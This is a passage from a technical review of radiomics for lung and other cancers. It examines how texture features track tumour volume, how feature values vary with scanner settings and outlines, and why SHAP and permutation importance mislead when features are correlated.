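Large tumours often outgrow their blood supply and die at the centre, which could make them more heterogeneous. The correlation between texture features and volume might therefore reflect biology and not just arithmetic. Shuffling inside the outline can't rule this out completely, because it scatters the dead tissue without removing it. Comparison with the volume baseline is a better test. If the features had measured dead tissue beyond what a tumour's size already implied, the signature should have predicted survival better than volume did, but it did not do so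 in Welch's data.

### The safeguards

Welch and colleagues recommend testing whether a radiomic model adds anything to accepted clinical factors, checking features for hidden dependencies and for correlations with each other, and using open-source software.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume baseline: predict the same outcome in the same patients from volume alone | a signature that adds nothing to size | which features are responsible |
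| Shuffled control: recompute the features after scrambling the voxels | a "texture" feature that doesn't depend on arrangement | features that depend on brightness or on the outline, which shuffling inside the outline leaves alone |
| Normalised features: divide by the number of runs, zones or voxels | predictive power that came only from the count | other links with size, including nonlinear ones |

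Bianchini, Santinha and colleagues (2020), in *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images*, scanned an artificial pelvis on three MRI machines. Its four "tumours" were mixtures of gel and polystyrene balls, and the team marked out regions of four sizes in them. Of 944 features, about 3% hardly changed when the team shuffled the voxels, and 10.6% of the non-shape features correlated strongly with shape. Nineteen features met both conditions, and the team recommended excluding them in advance because they describe shape rather than texture. Artificial tumours suit this test better than real ones because nothing about the gel makes a larger region more varied, so any link between a feature and size must come largely from the feature's formula.

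Another option is to discard every feature that correlates strongly with size. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature*, did this for 183 patients with kidney cancer. Starting from 1,160 features, they removed redundant ones, then those that depended on CT slice thickness, then those whose correlation with the tumour's longest diameter was above 0.7 or below −0.7. The remaining features still divided the patients into two groups, and patients in one group died of the cancer at three times the rate of those in the other (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.7). So radiomic features can contain information about survival beyond size, at least in kidney cancer, but the evidence is limited. The team built and tested the groups on the same patients, and a feature with a correlation of 0.69 could stay in even though it shares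 nearly half its variation with diameter.

Dividing features by volume is an even cruder correction. *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes*, a phantom study of volume dependence, reports that Roy and colleagues tried this on breast tumours. They divided or multiplied each feature by volume, depending on whether it rose or fell with volume, and handled nonlinear relationships separately. Some features still correlated with volume afterwards.

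Researchers can fix the size of the region when the research question allows it. *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) used spheres of 1.5 cm radius in every patient's liver, and models trained on mesh volume alone reached AUCs of only 0.50 and 0.60. This isn't possible for a lung tumour, because the tumour's outline determines the size of the region.

### Whether recent studies use them

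Some groups have built the checks into their software. In *Unraveling Radiomics Complexity*, Ait Lhaj Loutfi, Boblea Podasca and colleagues (2024) extended the volume baseline to whole families of features. In five groups totalling 2,104 patients, they trained separate models on shape, intensity, texture and filtered features, and on combinations of them, then kept the simplest set that no more complex set significantly outperformed. In 506 people with lung cancer, intensity features distinguished adenocarcinoma from other types with an AUC of 0.76, and adding filtered features raised it only to 0.77. Shape features were sufficient for two kinds of brain tumour. Texture features justified the added complexity in one of the five groups, kidney cancer on MRI. With a few hundred patients per group, such tests can miss small gains, and none of the five outcomes was survival.

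Ait Lhaj Loutfi, Provost and colleagues (2026) automate this comparison in a free program, described in *Medical Image Analysis with Machine Learning (MEDiml)*. They accept Welch's result and write that volume alone provides most of the prognostic information for lung cancer survival, making texture features redundant.

READII, listed in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, runs PyRadiomics on real scans and on scrambled copies that serve as controls. It can scramble the whole image, only the tumour or only what surrounds it. The software comes from the laboratory of Welch's co-author Benjamin Haibe-Kains, which was still releasing new versions in January 2025. BHKLab's *Usage Guide* for a related project lists the 2014 lung scans among its data, downloaded in April 2025.

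There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many studies run these checks, and practice in individual papers is mixed. *Imaging-based assessment of response to olaparib in platinum-sensitive relapsed ovarian cancer patients*, a 2025 study, measured volume separately but also chose energy as one of three features that "quantify heterogeneity". It left out more complex features partly because they are harder to interpret. If a metastasis halves in volume during treatment while its tissue stays the same, its energy also halves, and a reader who trusted that description would conclude that the metastasis had become more uniform.

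A test for correlation with volume can also include too few patients to be conclusive. *A CT-Based Radiomic Signature Can Be Prognostic for 10-Months Overall Survival* describes a three-feature signature for head and neck cancer. One feature is volume itself, and another, run length non-uniformity, increases with volume. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between the whole signature and volume, which was not significant (p = 0.15). Those figures imply a test group of only about 17 patients, in which even a fairly strong correlation could fail to reach significance.

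For lung cancer, *Integration of intratumoral/peritumoral radiomics and deep learning for predicting overall survival*, also from 2025, reduced 1,316 features from inside the tumour to 12. These 12 features reached a c-index of 0.61 on the test patients (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.68). Volume alone reached 0.64 in Welch's study. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different patients, but a signature in this range could be measuring little besides tumour size. Ruling this out requires testing volume alone in the same patients.

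### Reading "high texture heterogeneity"

Suppose a model predicts a poor prognosis and the explanation given is "high texture heterogeneity", because grey-level non-uniformity had the highest importance score. The clinician looks for patchy tissue on the scan. If the tumour is large and even, the explanation seems wrong, and the clinician may dismiss a prediction that was reasonable for a tumour of that size. A patchy tumour would seem to confirm the explanation, although the patchiness had little to do with the feature's value and may even have lowered it.

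The clinician could also count tumour size twice, because it is already part of the cancer's stage. Someone who thinks "advanced stage, and heterogeneous as well" will treat the texture as a second reason for concern when it mostly reflects size again. The two non-uniformity features in Aerts's signature make this worse, since an explanation can list each one separately.

In the breast cancer dictionary by Gorji and colleagues, rewording the entry for high GLDM non-uniformity as "large or uniform tumour" would correct it. For Aerts's signature, an accurate explanation would be something like "high risk, mainly because the tumour has a volume of 65 cm³". Any clinician could understand that and check it against the scan, but they could also get the volume from the tumour outline without computing any texture features.

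## How far feature values depend on the scanner, the outline and the settings

Premise 4 also requires that a feature's value not depend on the scanner or the outline. A tumour doesn't change between two scans taken minutes apart, so if the scans give different values, a clinician could mistake an effect of the scanner for a change in the tumour.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Researchers measure the same tumours several times, and the ICC is roughly the share of the variation that comes from differences between tumours and not between repeats. It is 1 when the repeats agree perfectly, and about 0 when two scans of one tumour differ as much as scans of two different tumours. Bartholomeus, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of pulmonary nodule radiomic features on computed tomography*, use this version:

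ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E)

Here k is the number of repeats, and MS_R measures how far apart the tumours' averages are. MS_E measures how much the repeats disagree after removing any shift that affects all the tumours equally. The table shows two made-up features for three nodules, each scanned twice.

| Nodule | Feature 1, scans 1 and 2 | Feature 2, scans 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
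| A | 10, 12 | 19, 21 |
| B | 20, 18 | 20, 18 |
| C | 30, 30 | 21, 21 |
| ICC | 0.98 | 0 |

When two features have the same measurement error, the one that varies more between patients has a higher intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Using the ICC to select stable features therefore favours those that depend on tumour size, which varies widely between patients.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good ICC. Bartholomeus and colleagues call an ICC above 0.9 excellent and one between 0.75 and 0.9 good. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Using CT texture analysis*, call 0.75 or above excellent. They had specialists outline 42 lung lesions twice, and 251 of 435 features reached 0.75. In their abstract, they count 361 features as repeatable, using a cut-off of 0.6.

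Other studies report the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which has the same maximum of 1 but also falls when one scan gives consistently higher values than the other. Agreement can be poor even when the settings stay the same. Bianconi, Fravolini and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lesion Delineation and Intensity Quantisation*, describe an earlier study that scanned patients twice within 15 minutes and found a CCC above 0.9 for only 29 of 329 features.

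### Radiation dose

At a lower dose, fewer X-rays reach the detector, so the image is noisier. In theory, cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. The evenly solid imaginary tumour had an entropy of 2.1 bits with 25 HU of noise and would have 3.1 bits with 50 HU.

Bartholomeus and colleagues scanned each patient four times in about 20 minutes on one machine, lowering the X-ray output in steps to a quarter of its starting level. They analysed 32 nodules in 12 patients. Of the 100 features they computed without a filter, 15 had an ICC above 0.9 and 30 had one below 0.5.

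| Feature | ICC across four doses |
| --- | --- |
| Grey-level non-uniformity (GLRLM) | 0.97 |
| Volume | 0.96 |
| 90th percentile | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.83 |
| Sphericity | 0.81 |
| Kurtosis | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.54 |
| Variance | 0.29 |

Thirteen of the 15 most stable features increase with tumour size. They are the ten size measures among the shape features and three versions of grey-level non-uniformity. The other two are the informational measures of correlation, which are hard to picture. The team outlined the nodules again on every scan, so some of the disagreement comes from the outlines. The nodules were small, with a median diameter of 7.1 mm, and a nodule of that size fills about 190 voxels of 1 mm.

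The team then tried to correct for dose by using a straight-line formula to predict each feature's full-dose value from its low-dose value. The correction generally worked less well as the dose fell. At the lowest dose, it explained 88% of the variation in entropy but only 5% of the variation in kurtosis.

### Reconstruction

Reconstruction is the calculation that turns X-ray measurements into an image. The traditional method, filtered back projection, leaves a lot of noise in low-dose scans. Some newer scanners use a neural network trained to make these scans look like high-dose ones.

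Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility*, compared reconstruction methods in 94 patients on one scanner. In the low-dose scans, noise in the windpipe was 42 HU with filtered back projection and 24 HU with deep learning reconstruction at full strength. At those noise levels, an evenly solid nodule would have an entropy of about 2.8 bits in the first image and 2.0 in the second, although both images come from the same X-rays. This difference is about as large as that between the solid and part-solid imaginary tumours.

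Agreement between standard-dose and low-dose scans was much better than in the study by Bartholomeus and colleagues. The average concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was about 0.98 for first-order and shape features and 0.90 to 0.91 for texture features, but below 0.75 for features calculated from wavelet-filtered copies of the images. When Zhu and colleagues compared different reconstructions of the same low-dose scan, the average CCC for texture features was between 0.88 and 0.93.

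The nodules probably explain part of the improvement. They averaged 15 mm across and ranged from ground-glass to solid, so their mean densities would have differed by hundreds of HU, and a wide spread raises the CCC. Feature values also varied more across reconstructions in smaller nodules, by an average of 14% in those under 10 mm and 5% in those of 20 to 30 mm.

### Slice thickness

A thicker slice mixes more lung into the voxels at a nodule's edge. Suppose a solid nodule measures 40 HU and the lung above it measures −500 HU. A 0.6 mm slice through the top of the nodule can record 40 HU. If a 2 mm slice includes only the top 0.6 mm of the nodule, tissue fills 30% of the voxel and the recorded value is −338 HU, which looks like ground glass.

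Emaminejad, Wahi-Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility of lung nodule radiomic features*, used raw scanner data from 89 people with solid nodules to produce 36 versions of each scan. The versions combined four simulated doses, three slice thicknesses and three kernels, which are filters that make an image either smoother or sharper but noisier. None of the 226 features had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.9 or more across all 36 versions. The two closest features, mean and median, reached about 0.85.

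The next table shows how many features reached 0.9 when the team varied one setting and held the other two fixed. A feature counts if it did so for at least one combination of the fixed settings.

| Setting varied | First-order (19) | Texture (63) | First-order on wavelet copies (144) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose | 94% | 42% | 40% |
| Kernel | 84% | 31% | 28% |
| Slice thickness | 1 feature | 1 feature | 3 features |

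The settings also interact. Emaminejad and colleagues found that with a smooth kernel and 2 mm slices, 100 features were stable when the dose changed, but with a sharp kernel and 0.6 mm slices, only 19 were. The lowest dose was deliberately extreme, at a tenth of an already low screening dose, but the slice thicknesses, from 0.6 to 2 mm, were ordinary. They kept the same outline when they changed the dose or kernel but needed a new one for each slice thickness, so the outlines may account for some of the effect of slice thickness.

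### Who drew the outline

*The impact of Inter-observation variation on radiomic features of pulmonary nodules* compared outlines of 232 nodules drawn by six doctors and a computer program. The usual measure of overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The others' median scores against the most experienced radiologist's outlines ranged from 0.66, for a doctor from outside radiology, to 0.80.

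Those scores look poor partly because the nodules were tiny, with a median diameter of 5.6 mm. Two spheres with the same centre and diameters of 5.6 mm and 4.7 mm would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.75. Their surfaces would be less than half a millimetre apart, but the smaller sphere would contain about 40% fewer voxels.

The overall concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures agreement across all seven outlines, was at least 0.75 for 86% of the 1,246 features. Features from ground-glass nodules were the least stable because these nodules have faint edges.

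Bianconi and colleagues got a much less reassuring result from 206 nodules, each outlined by four radiologists. They left out features that depend on volume, and only 30 of the remaining 88 were stable. They measured the percentage difference in a feature's value between outlines, which doesn't improve when nodules vary widely. A feature counted as stable if the average difference was at most 10% of the sum of the two values, so one value could typically be about 22% higher than the other.

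That measure can also exaggerate small differences. A change in mean density from 10 to 20 HU counts as a 33% difference, although it is barely visible on a scan.

### Bin width

Some variation comes from the bin width set in the software. The five voxels used earlier to illustrate discretisation give different results with bins of 25 HU and 50 HU.

| Intensity (HU) | Level with 25 HU bins | Level with 50 HU bins |
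| --- | --- | --- |
| −60 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 |
| 27 | 5 | 3 |
| 48 | 5 | 3 |
| **Entropy** | **1.92 bits** | **1.37 bits** |
| **Uniformity** | **0.28** | **0.44** |

Grouping voxel intensities into wider bins makes the same tumour look more uniform. This may do little harm within one study, because every tumour gets the same bin width. But a clinician who compares a patient's entropy with a threshold from another paper needs to know which bin width that paper used.

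Bianconi and colleagues also tested four bin widths, from about 3 to 23 HU, on 517 nodules. Twelve of the 13 first-order features were stable, mostly because their formulas don't use the bins, but only 16 of the 75 texture features were stable. The next table shows the share of features in each family that were stable to the outline alone, in the study with seven outlines, and the share that were stable to both the outline and the bin width.

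| Family | Seven outlines, CCC at least 0.75 | Outline and bin width, difference at most 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order | 15 of 18 | 4 of 13 |
| Shape | 11 of 14 | not tested |
| GLCM | 21 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| GLRLM | 13 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| GLSZM | 13 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| GLDM | 11 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| NGTDM | not tested | 0 of 5 |
| LoG copies | 403 of 440 | not tested |
| Wavelet copies | 584 of 704 | not tested |

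### Voxel spacing

The standard texture matrices measure distance in voxels, so a 0.7 mm step within a slice counts the same as a 5 mm step between slices. Of the GLCM's 13 directions, four stay within a slice and nine cross into the next one. If all 13 are averaged equally, the nine that compare tissue at least 5 mm apart get more than two thirds of the weight.

Resampling to cubic voxels makes the spacing equal in all directions but can blend the values of very different tissues. If a voxel of solid tumour at 40 HU lies directly below a voxel of lung at −500 HU in the next slice, linear interpolation at 1 mm intervals across the 5 mm gap gives −68, −176, −284 and −392 HU. These values form a gradual transition that may not exist in the patient.

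Corral Fontecha and colleagues' 2026 extension of PyRadiomics is designed to account for voxels that are longer in one dimension than in the others. For the grey-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM), it computes each feature in every direction as usual, then gives less weight to directions in which a step between voxels covers more millimetres. With voxels of 0.7 by 0.7 by 5 mm, the nine directions that cross slices would drop from 69% of the weight to 32%.

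For run, zone and dependence features, the software would replace each tall voxel in this case with a stack of seven identical copies. The number of copies has to be whole, so the software treats a voxel 1 mm wide and 2.5 mm tall as if it were 2 mm tall. The copies add no new intensities, but they lengthen runs and enlarge zones.

Tests on synthetic images showed that the software works as intended. With cubic voxels, all 75 texture features matched standard PyRadiomics. With taller voxels, the typical change ranged from 10% for GLCM features to 49% for GLDM features. The tests did not show that the new values are more repeatable or more useful for patients. The new mode also has no agreed reference values.

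In a companion study, *Physically Aware Radiomics Without Interpolation*, Corral Fontecha, Miranda Bautista and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 685 lung nodules. The new values were close to those from the original voxels (median ICC 0.998), while values from resampled scans were less so (0.946). Agreement across all the ways of handling spacing was best for first-order features (0.93) and worst for GLDM (0.82) and GLSZM (0.77) features.

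Accounting for voxel spacing did not improve the prediction of malignancy. In the main comparison, models using the original voxels and models using the spacing-aware method both had an AUC of 0.76. These models used only two GLSZM features, and the identical scores suggest that the method changed neither. The two approaches also performed about equally well in models with more features. Resampling did slightly worse, at 0.73, and much worse on a small set of 46 nodules from elsewhere (0.47 against 0.62).

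### What standardisation settled

The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative tackled a more basic problem, that different programs gave different values for the same feature on the same image. According to *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics*, 25 research teams computed 169 features with their own software and revised their methods to make the results match. They began with a simple artificial image, and then 15 teams used a CT scan of a lung cancer. At first, for 77% of the features on the artificial image and 65% on the scan, fewer than three teams agreed on the value. By the end, at least six teams agreed on the value for 95% of the features on the artificial image and 91% on the scan.

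Programmers can now check their software against these reference values, and each feature's name refers to one agreed formula, which is necessary for interpreting the feature. But the initiative did not choose a single way to prepare a scan. *The ImSURE phantoms* describes five sets of processing steps for the lung cancer image, which differ in interpolation and binning, among other things. The benchmark tumour's mean density can therefore be 13 or −49 HU, depending on the steps used, and both are correct reference values.

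The standard also covers only the steps after the image is made. Zwanenburg and colleagues leave scanning to other groups, such as the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance. Emaminejad and colleagues note that this alliance had recommended scan settings for measuring nodule volume, but that nobody had recommended settings for the other features. Even a program that follows the standard perfectly would report different entropies for the 42 HU and 24 HU reconstructions. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*, a 2025 review, still lists scan settings, outlines and software among the reasons that few hospitals use radiomics.

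### Dropping or correcting unstable features

One response is to keep only the stable features. *Identification of CT radiomic features robust to acquisition and segmentation variations* tested this in patients who had radiotherapy for lung cancer at two centres. Each patient had a high-dose and a low-dose scan, and a second person outlined 50 of the tumours. Only 21 of 106 features scored above 0.75 on every comparison, but individually those 21 tended to predict outcomes better than the rest.

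Which features are stable depends on the study. Bianconi and colleagues found that the maximum, minimum, range and entropy were the only first-order features stable to both outline and bin width. But when Bartholomeus and colleagues changed the dose, the ICC was 0.32 for the minimum, 0.39 for the range and 0.54 for entropy. Bianconi's team had first clipped intensities to between −583 and 137 HU, so many nodules probably kept the same minimum or maximum whoever outlined them. In the study by Emaminejad and colleagues, no feature passed all the tests together.

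Researchers can also keep features that vary between scanners and correct their values, which is called harmonisation. The most common method, ComBat, estimates how far each scanner or protocol shifts and stretches a feature's values, then reverses the effect. Because it makes these estimates from groups of patients, it can also remove real differences between the groups. If one hospital treats more part-solid nodules than another, for example, the correction may remove part of the resulting difference in feature values.

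Huchthausen, Shi and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in 331 scans of lung nodules, described in *Training Set Augmentation and Biology-Aware Harmonization Improve Radiomic Models*. The scans differed in scanner manufacturer, tube voltage, X-ray source size and use of contrast agent. The nodules fell into three groups: those at an early stage, later nodules that proved benign and later nodules that proved malignant. The table gives the share of 107 features on which the scan differences had no detectable effect.

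| Harmonisation | Features with no detectable effect |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15% |
| All scans together | 13% |
| All scans together, with the group as an extra variable | 41% |
| Each group separately | 94% |

Contrast agent caused much of the problem. Doctors give it more often when they suspect cancer, and it tends to build up more in tumours than in healthy tissue, so a single correction doesn't suit every group. Among the later benign nodules, contrast had no detectable effect on any feature before harmonisation, but affected 45% of features after the scans were harmonised together.

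The 94% figure overstates how well ComBat removed the differences between protocols, because the team checked for remaining differences in the same scans it had harmonised. One group also had only 36 scans, too few to reveal small effects. Separate harmonisation didn't predict cancer any better than adding the group as a variable, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.74 respectively.

To harmonise the training data, Huchthausen and colleagues needed to know which of the later nodules were malignant. Harmonising a new patient's scan doesn't require a diagnosis, but the scan has to come from a protocol included in the training data.

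A harmonised value is also harder to check. If ComBat lowers every mean density from one scanner by 15 HU, a nodule that measures 40 HU on the screen will appear as 25 HU in the model's explanation. A clinician who compares the two would reasonably suspect an error.

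## Whether importance scores on radiomic features explain a model

The explanation that comes with a radiomic model usually shows only the few features with the highest importance scores. Premise 5 is that these scores correctly show which features affected the prediction. This is roughly true for a model with a few unrelated inputs. But many radiomic features nearly duplicate one another, so two models that always make the same predictions can have different explanations.

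### SHAP values and permutation importance

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted SHAP values from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP values divide the gap between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the model's features. The method starts at the average, reveals the patient's feature values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction. The credit can depend on the order, so a feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all possible orders.

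Suppose a model gives small nodules a 10% risk of cancer whatever their edge, large smooth nodules 30%, and large spiculated nodules 70%. Half of all nodules are large, half are spiculated, and the two properties are unrelated, so the average risk is 30%. The table shows how SHAP explains the 70% for a patient whose nodule is large and spiculated.

| Order | Credit to size | Credit to spiculation |
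| --- | --- | --- |
| Size first | 30% to 50%: +20 | 50% to 70%: +20 |
| Spiculation first | 40% to 70%: +30 | 30% to 40%: +10 |
| SHAP value (average) | +25 | +15 |

The two values add up to 40 points, which is exactly the gap between this patient and the average. The general formula for feature j is:

SHAP value of j = Σ [ |F|! (n − |F| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(F and j) − f(F) ]

F is a set of features already revealed, |F| is its size, f(F) is the expected prediction given those features, and n is the total number of features. The sum runs over every set F that leaves out j, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in F come before j. With 84 features there are about 10²⁵ such sets, so software needs shortcuts. A common one assumes that the features are independent and fills in the unknown ones with values from other patients. In a linear model, the order then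 makes no difference and the formula shrinks to:

SHAP value = weight × (patient's value − average value)

To rank features for a whole dataset, researchers usually average the size of each feature's SHAP values over all patients.

Permutation importance, which Liang and colleagues used to rank their kidney features, measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy. It is the fall in AUC when the software shuffles that feature's values among the patients.

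### Two models that always agree

In a simplified example, tumour volume and grey-level non-uniformity are both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equal in every patient. This only slightly simplifies the correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 in Welch's data. One patient has a value of 2 for both features. Model 1 gives each feature a weight of 0.5, while Model 2 gives volume a weight of 1 and ignores non-uniformity. Both models have an AUC of 0.70.

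| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction for this patient | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of volume | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP value of non-uniformity | 1 | 0 |
| AUC after shuffling volume | about 0.64 | 0.50 |
| AUC after shuffling non-uniformity | about 0.64 | 0.70 |

The predictions are identical for every patient, but one explanation assigns half the importance to texture and the other assigns it none. A clinician would look for uneven tissue after reading the first explanation, but at the tumour's size after reading the second.

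Each explanation describes its own model correctly, but the data give no reason to prefer either model, so the choice between them can depend on a technical setting such as the penalty. A LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which is 1 for both models, so chance variation in the sample decides which feature it keeps. A ridge penalty uses the squares of the weights, so it favours Model 1, because 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1.

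Dropping the assumption that features are independent doesn't solve the problem. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, which account for how the unknown features depend on the known ones. In this example, each feature determines the other, so whichever is revealed first gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each feature has a SHAP value of 1 in both models, so non-uniformity gets half the credit in Model 2 even though that model never uses it.

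Sharing credit among correlated features also distorts rankings. If a model has five near-identical size features with a weight of 0.2 each, a kurtosis feature with a weight of 0.3 will rank first, even though the size features have a combined weight of 1. Adding up the SHAP values of correlated features avoids this. In the earlier example, volume and non-uniformity together have a value of 2 in both models. But someone then has to name the group, and "size" and "texture" would again lead the clinician to look at different things.

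Shuffling also produces combinations of feature values that no patient could have. It can pair a 6 mm nodule with the non-uniformity of a 60 mm tumour, and the model's prediction for that combination has no basis in the training data. SHAP approximations that assume features are independent have the same flaw.

### From the model to the tumour

An importance score describes how a model uses a feature. It can correctly show that non-uniformity raised a prediction by 1 even if the tumour is not heterogeneous, and neither the score nor the presence of heterogeneity would imply that heterogeneity shortens survival. The scores are still useful to developers, who would know that something was wrong if a model's most important input were slice thickness.

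Researchers often go further and present the top features as discoveries about the disease. Demircioğlu (2022), in *Evaluation of the dependence of radiomic features on the machine learning model*, tested whether such discoveries depend on the model. The study combined eight feature selection methods with eight classifiers on 14 public datasets, five of them from lung cancer, and compared each dataset's best model with the other 63. Of these other models, 58% had an AUC that was not significantly different from the best model's. On the lung datasets, the number of such models ranged from 14 to 53.

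The tied models had mostly chosen different features, with an average similarity to the best model of 0.19 on a scale where 1 means the same selection. The chosen features were more strongly related, with an average correlation of 0.71, so the models were often using different features to capture similar information. Small datasets make ties more likely, because only a large difference in AUC reaches significance, but most radiomic studies are also small. Demircioğlu concludes that relying on the features of a single model is misleading.

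*Combination of Whole-Body Baseline CT Radiomics and Clinical Parameters to Predict Response*, a melanoma study, found the same instability within a single method. The method selected about seven of more than five thousand features, and the selection changed with each split of the data. The researchers decided that reporting individual features would not be productive.

### A lung study that uses SHAP

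Novielli, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Structural and Functional Imaging*, used SHAP to explain a model that distinguishes metastases in the lung from primary lung tumours. They had PET and CT features for 468 patients, 105 of whom had metastases. To balance the groups, they drew 105 of the other 363 patients at random, trained XGBoost models with ten-fold cross-validation, and repeated this 100 times.

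| Features | Number | AUC (mean ± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CT | 41 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| PET | 43 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| PET and CT | 84 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

The top-ranked feature was SUVmin, the lowest uptake of radioactive glucose in the lesion, and low values pushed predictions towards metastasis. Novielli and colleagues suggest that some metastases are less metabolically active, perhaps because of heterogeneity or the surrounding tissue. They also interpret the shorter runs on CT as a sign that metastases are more heterogeneous.

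More mundane explanations would fit the ranking equally well. SUVmin is the value of a single voxel, probably at the lesion's edge, so it depends on how the lesion is outlined. Many programs outline a PET lesion by including every voxel above a fixed percentage of its peak. If that happened here, SUVmin would carry nearly the same information as peak uptake, and the model could have used either. Small lesions also look less active on PET because the scanner blurs their signal into the surroundings, so a low SUVmin could partly reflect small size.

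Novielli and colleagues found that some features that were predictive in the CT or PET model became less relevant in the combined one, though the tumours were the same. They attribute this to possible redundancy between features and warn that SHAP has limitations when features are highly correlated. They did not test the model on patients from another source or report how often SUVmin ranked first in the 100 repeats. They still describe the results as "actionable insights to clinicians and radiologists".

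Neha and Shukla want researchers to report the size of a feature's effect together with its stability in resampled data and across repeated scans. Lung researchers have had the tools for part of this since at least 2015, when *Machine Learning methods for Quantitative Radiomic Biomarkers* (Parmar, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015) compared the stability and performance of 14 feature selection methods and 12 classifiers on data from 464 lung cancer patients.

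The advice would expose many chance findings, but it could mislead when features are near-duplicates. If a LASSO selected volume in half of the resamples and non-uniformity in the other half, each feature would look unreliable, even though the model had used tumour size every time. Non-uniformity would also pass the repeated-scan test, as it did in the dose study by Bartholomeus and colleagues.

Removing unstable features can also discard useful information, because information may be spread over several features and each is judged alone. Demircioğlu (2025), in *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics*, simulated repeated scans and found that features with poor reproducibility could still contribute significantly to predictions. This is a good argument about prediction, but it makes the model harder to explain, since no single feature then carries the information behind a prediction.

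### Colouring the tumour

Some researchers map where in the tumour a feature is high. Santinha and colleagues recommend such maps for a model's most important features, alongside methods such as SHAP.

Vuong, Tanadini-Lang and colleagues applied feature activation maps to a model that distinguishes adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma in *Radiomics Feature Activation Maps as a New Tool for Signature Interpretability* (2020). They trained the model on 73 patients and tested it on 32. The software divided the tumour and an 8 mm rim around it into blocks about 11 mm across (3 × 3 × 3 voxels) and recomputed the model's two features in every block. It coloured a block red if the value was above the training patients' median and blue if it was below.

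The model built on the tumour alone failed in the test patients, while the one that included the rim reached an AUC of about 0.73. The maps may explain this, because the share of red blocks for the texture feature differed significantly between the two cancers in the rim (p = 0.048) but not in the tumour (p = 0.46). Someone who knew only the feature's name would have looked for the difference inside the tumour.

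The rim result only just reached significance, and the blocks are too coarse for most nodules, since a 15 mm nodule has room for little more than one. The map also shows where a value is high but not what it means. Vuong and colleagues interpret high values of the texture feature, normalised zone size non-uniformity, as homogeneous tissue. But the feature, like its run-length counterpart, is highest when all the zones have the same size, so a red block could be one smooth zone or many single-voxel zones.

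In *Voxel‐wise supervised analysis of tumors with multimodal engineered features*, Escobar, Vauclin and colleagues (2022) use a model that analyses the tumour voxel by voxel. This finer scale would solve the problem of coarse blocks, but a reader would still have to know what a high value looks like.

### Using radiomic features to explain a neural network

In *Rad4XCNN*, Prinzi, Militello and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to classify breast lumps on ultrasound, then correlated each network's unnamed features with 474 radiomic features. If a correlation exceeded a threshold, they used the radiomic feature to describe the network's feature. This leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. In 115 lesions from a second hospital, their preferred network had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for models built on radiomic features.

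That gap weakens the explanations, because the radiomic features lack much of the information that makes the network accurate and so are unlikely to describe what it relies on. The thresholds were also low, from 0.30 to 0.45, and two rankings with a correlation of 0.45 share only about a fifth of their variation. A match also does not show that the network used that feature in its decision. The method found no matches for a vision transformer, a different type of network.

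Every match involved energy, total energy or one of three non-uniformity features. Prinzi and colleagues link these to brightness and to earlier findings about tumour biology. But all five increase with the size of the region, so the network may partly have been responding to the size of the lump. None of the two-dimensional shape features they also extracted matched, which counts against size as the whole explanation. They did not test directly whether size explains the matches.

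An earlier study of lung nodules also used radiologists' terms. In *Explaining Deep Features Using Radiologist-Defined Semantic Features and Traditional Quantitative Features*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2019) could explain 26 features from one network and 12 from another this way.

### Predicting the radiologist's descriptors

Brocki and Chung (2023) describe ConRad in *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models*. They trained a neural network to predict eight descriptors that radiologists had scored, including spiculation, lobulation, margin and diameter. They then fed the predicted descriptors and 107 PyRadiomics features into standard classifiers.

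They tested it on 854 nodules from a public collection. The table gives each classifier's accuracy with each set of inputs. A neural network that predicted malignancy directly from the images reached 0.891.

| Classifier | Descriptors only | Radiomic features only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.897 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.896 | 0.883 | 0.893 |
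| Random forest | 0.889 | 0.878 | 0.881 |
| Logistic regression | 0.893 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| Logistic regression with LASSO | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.896 |

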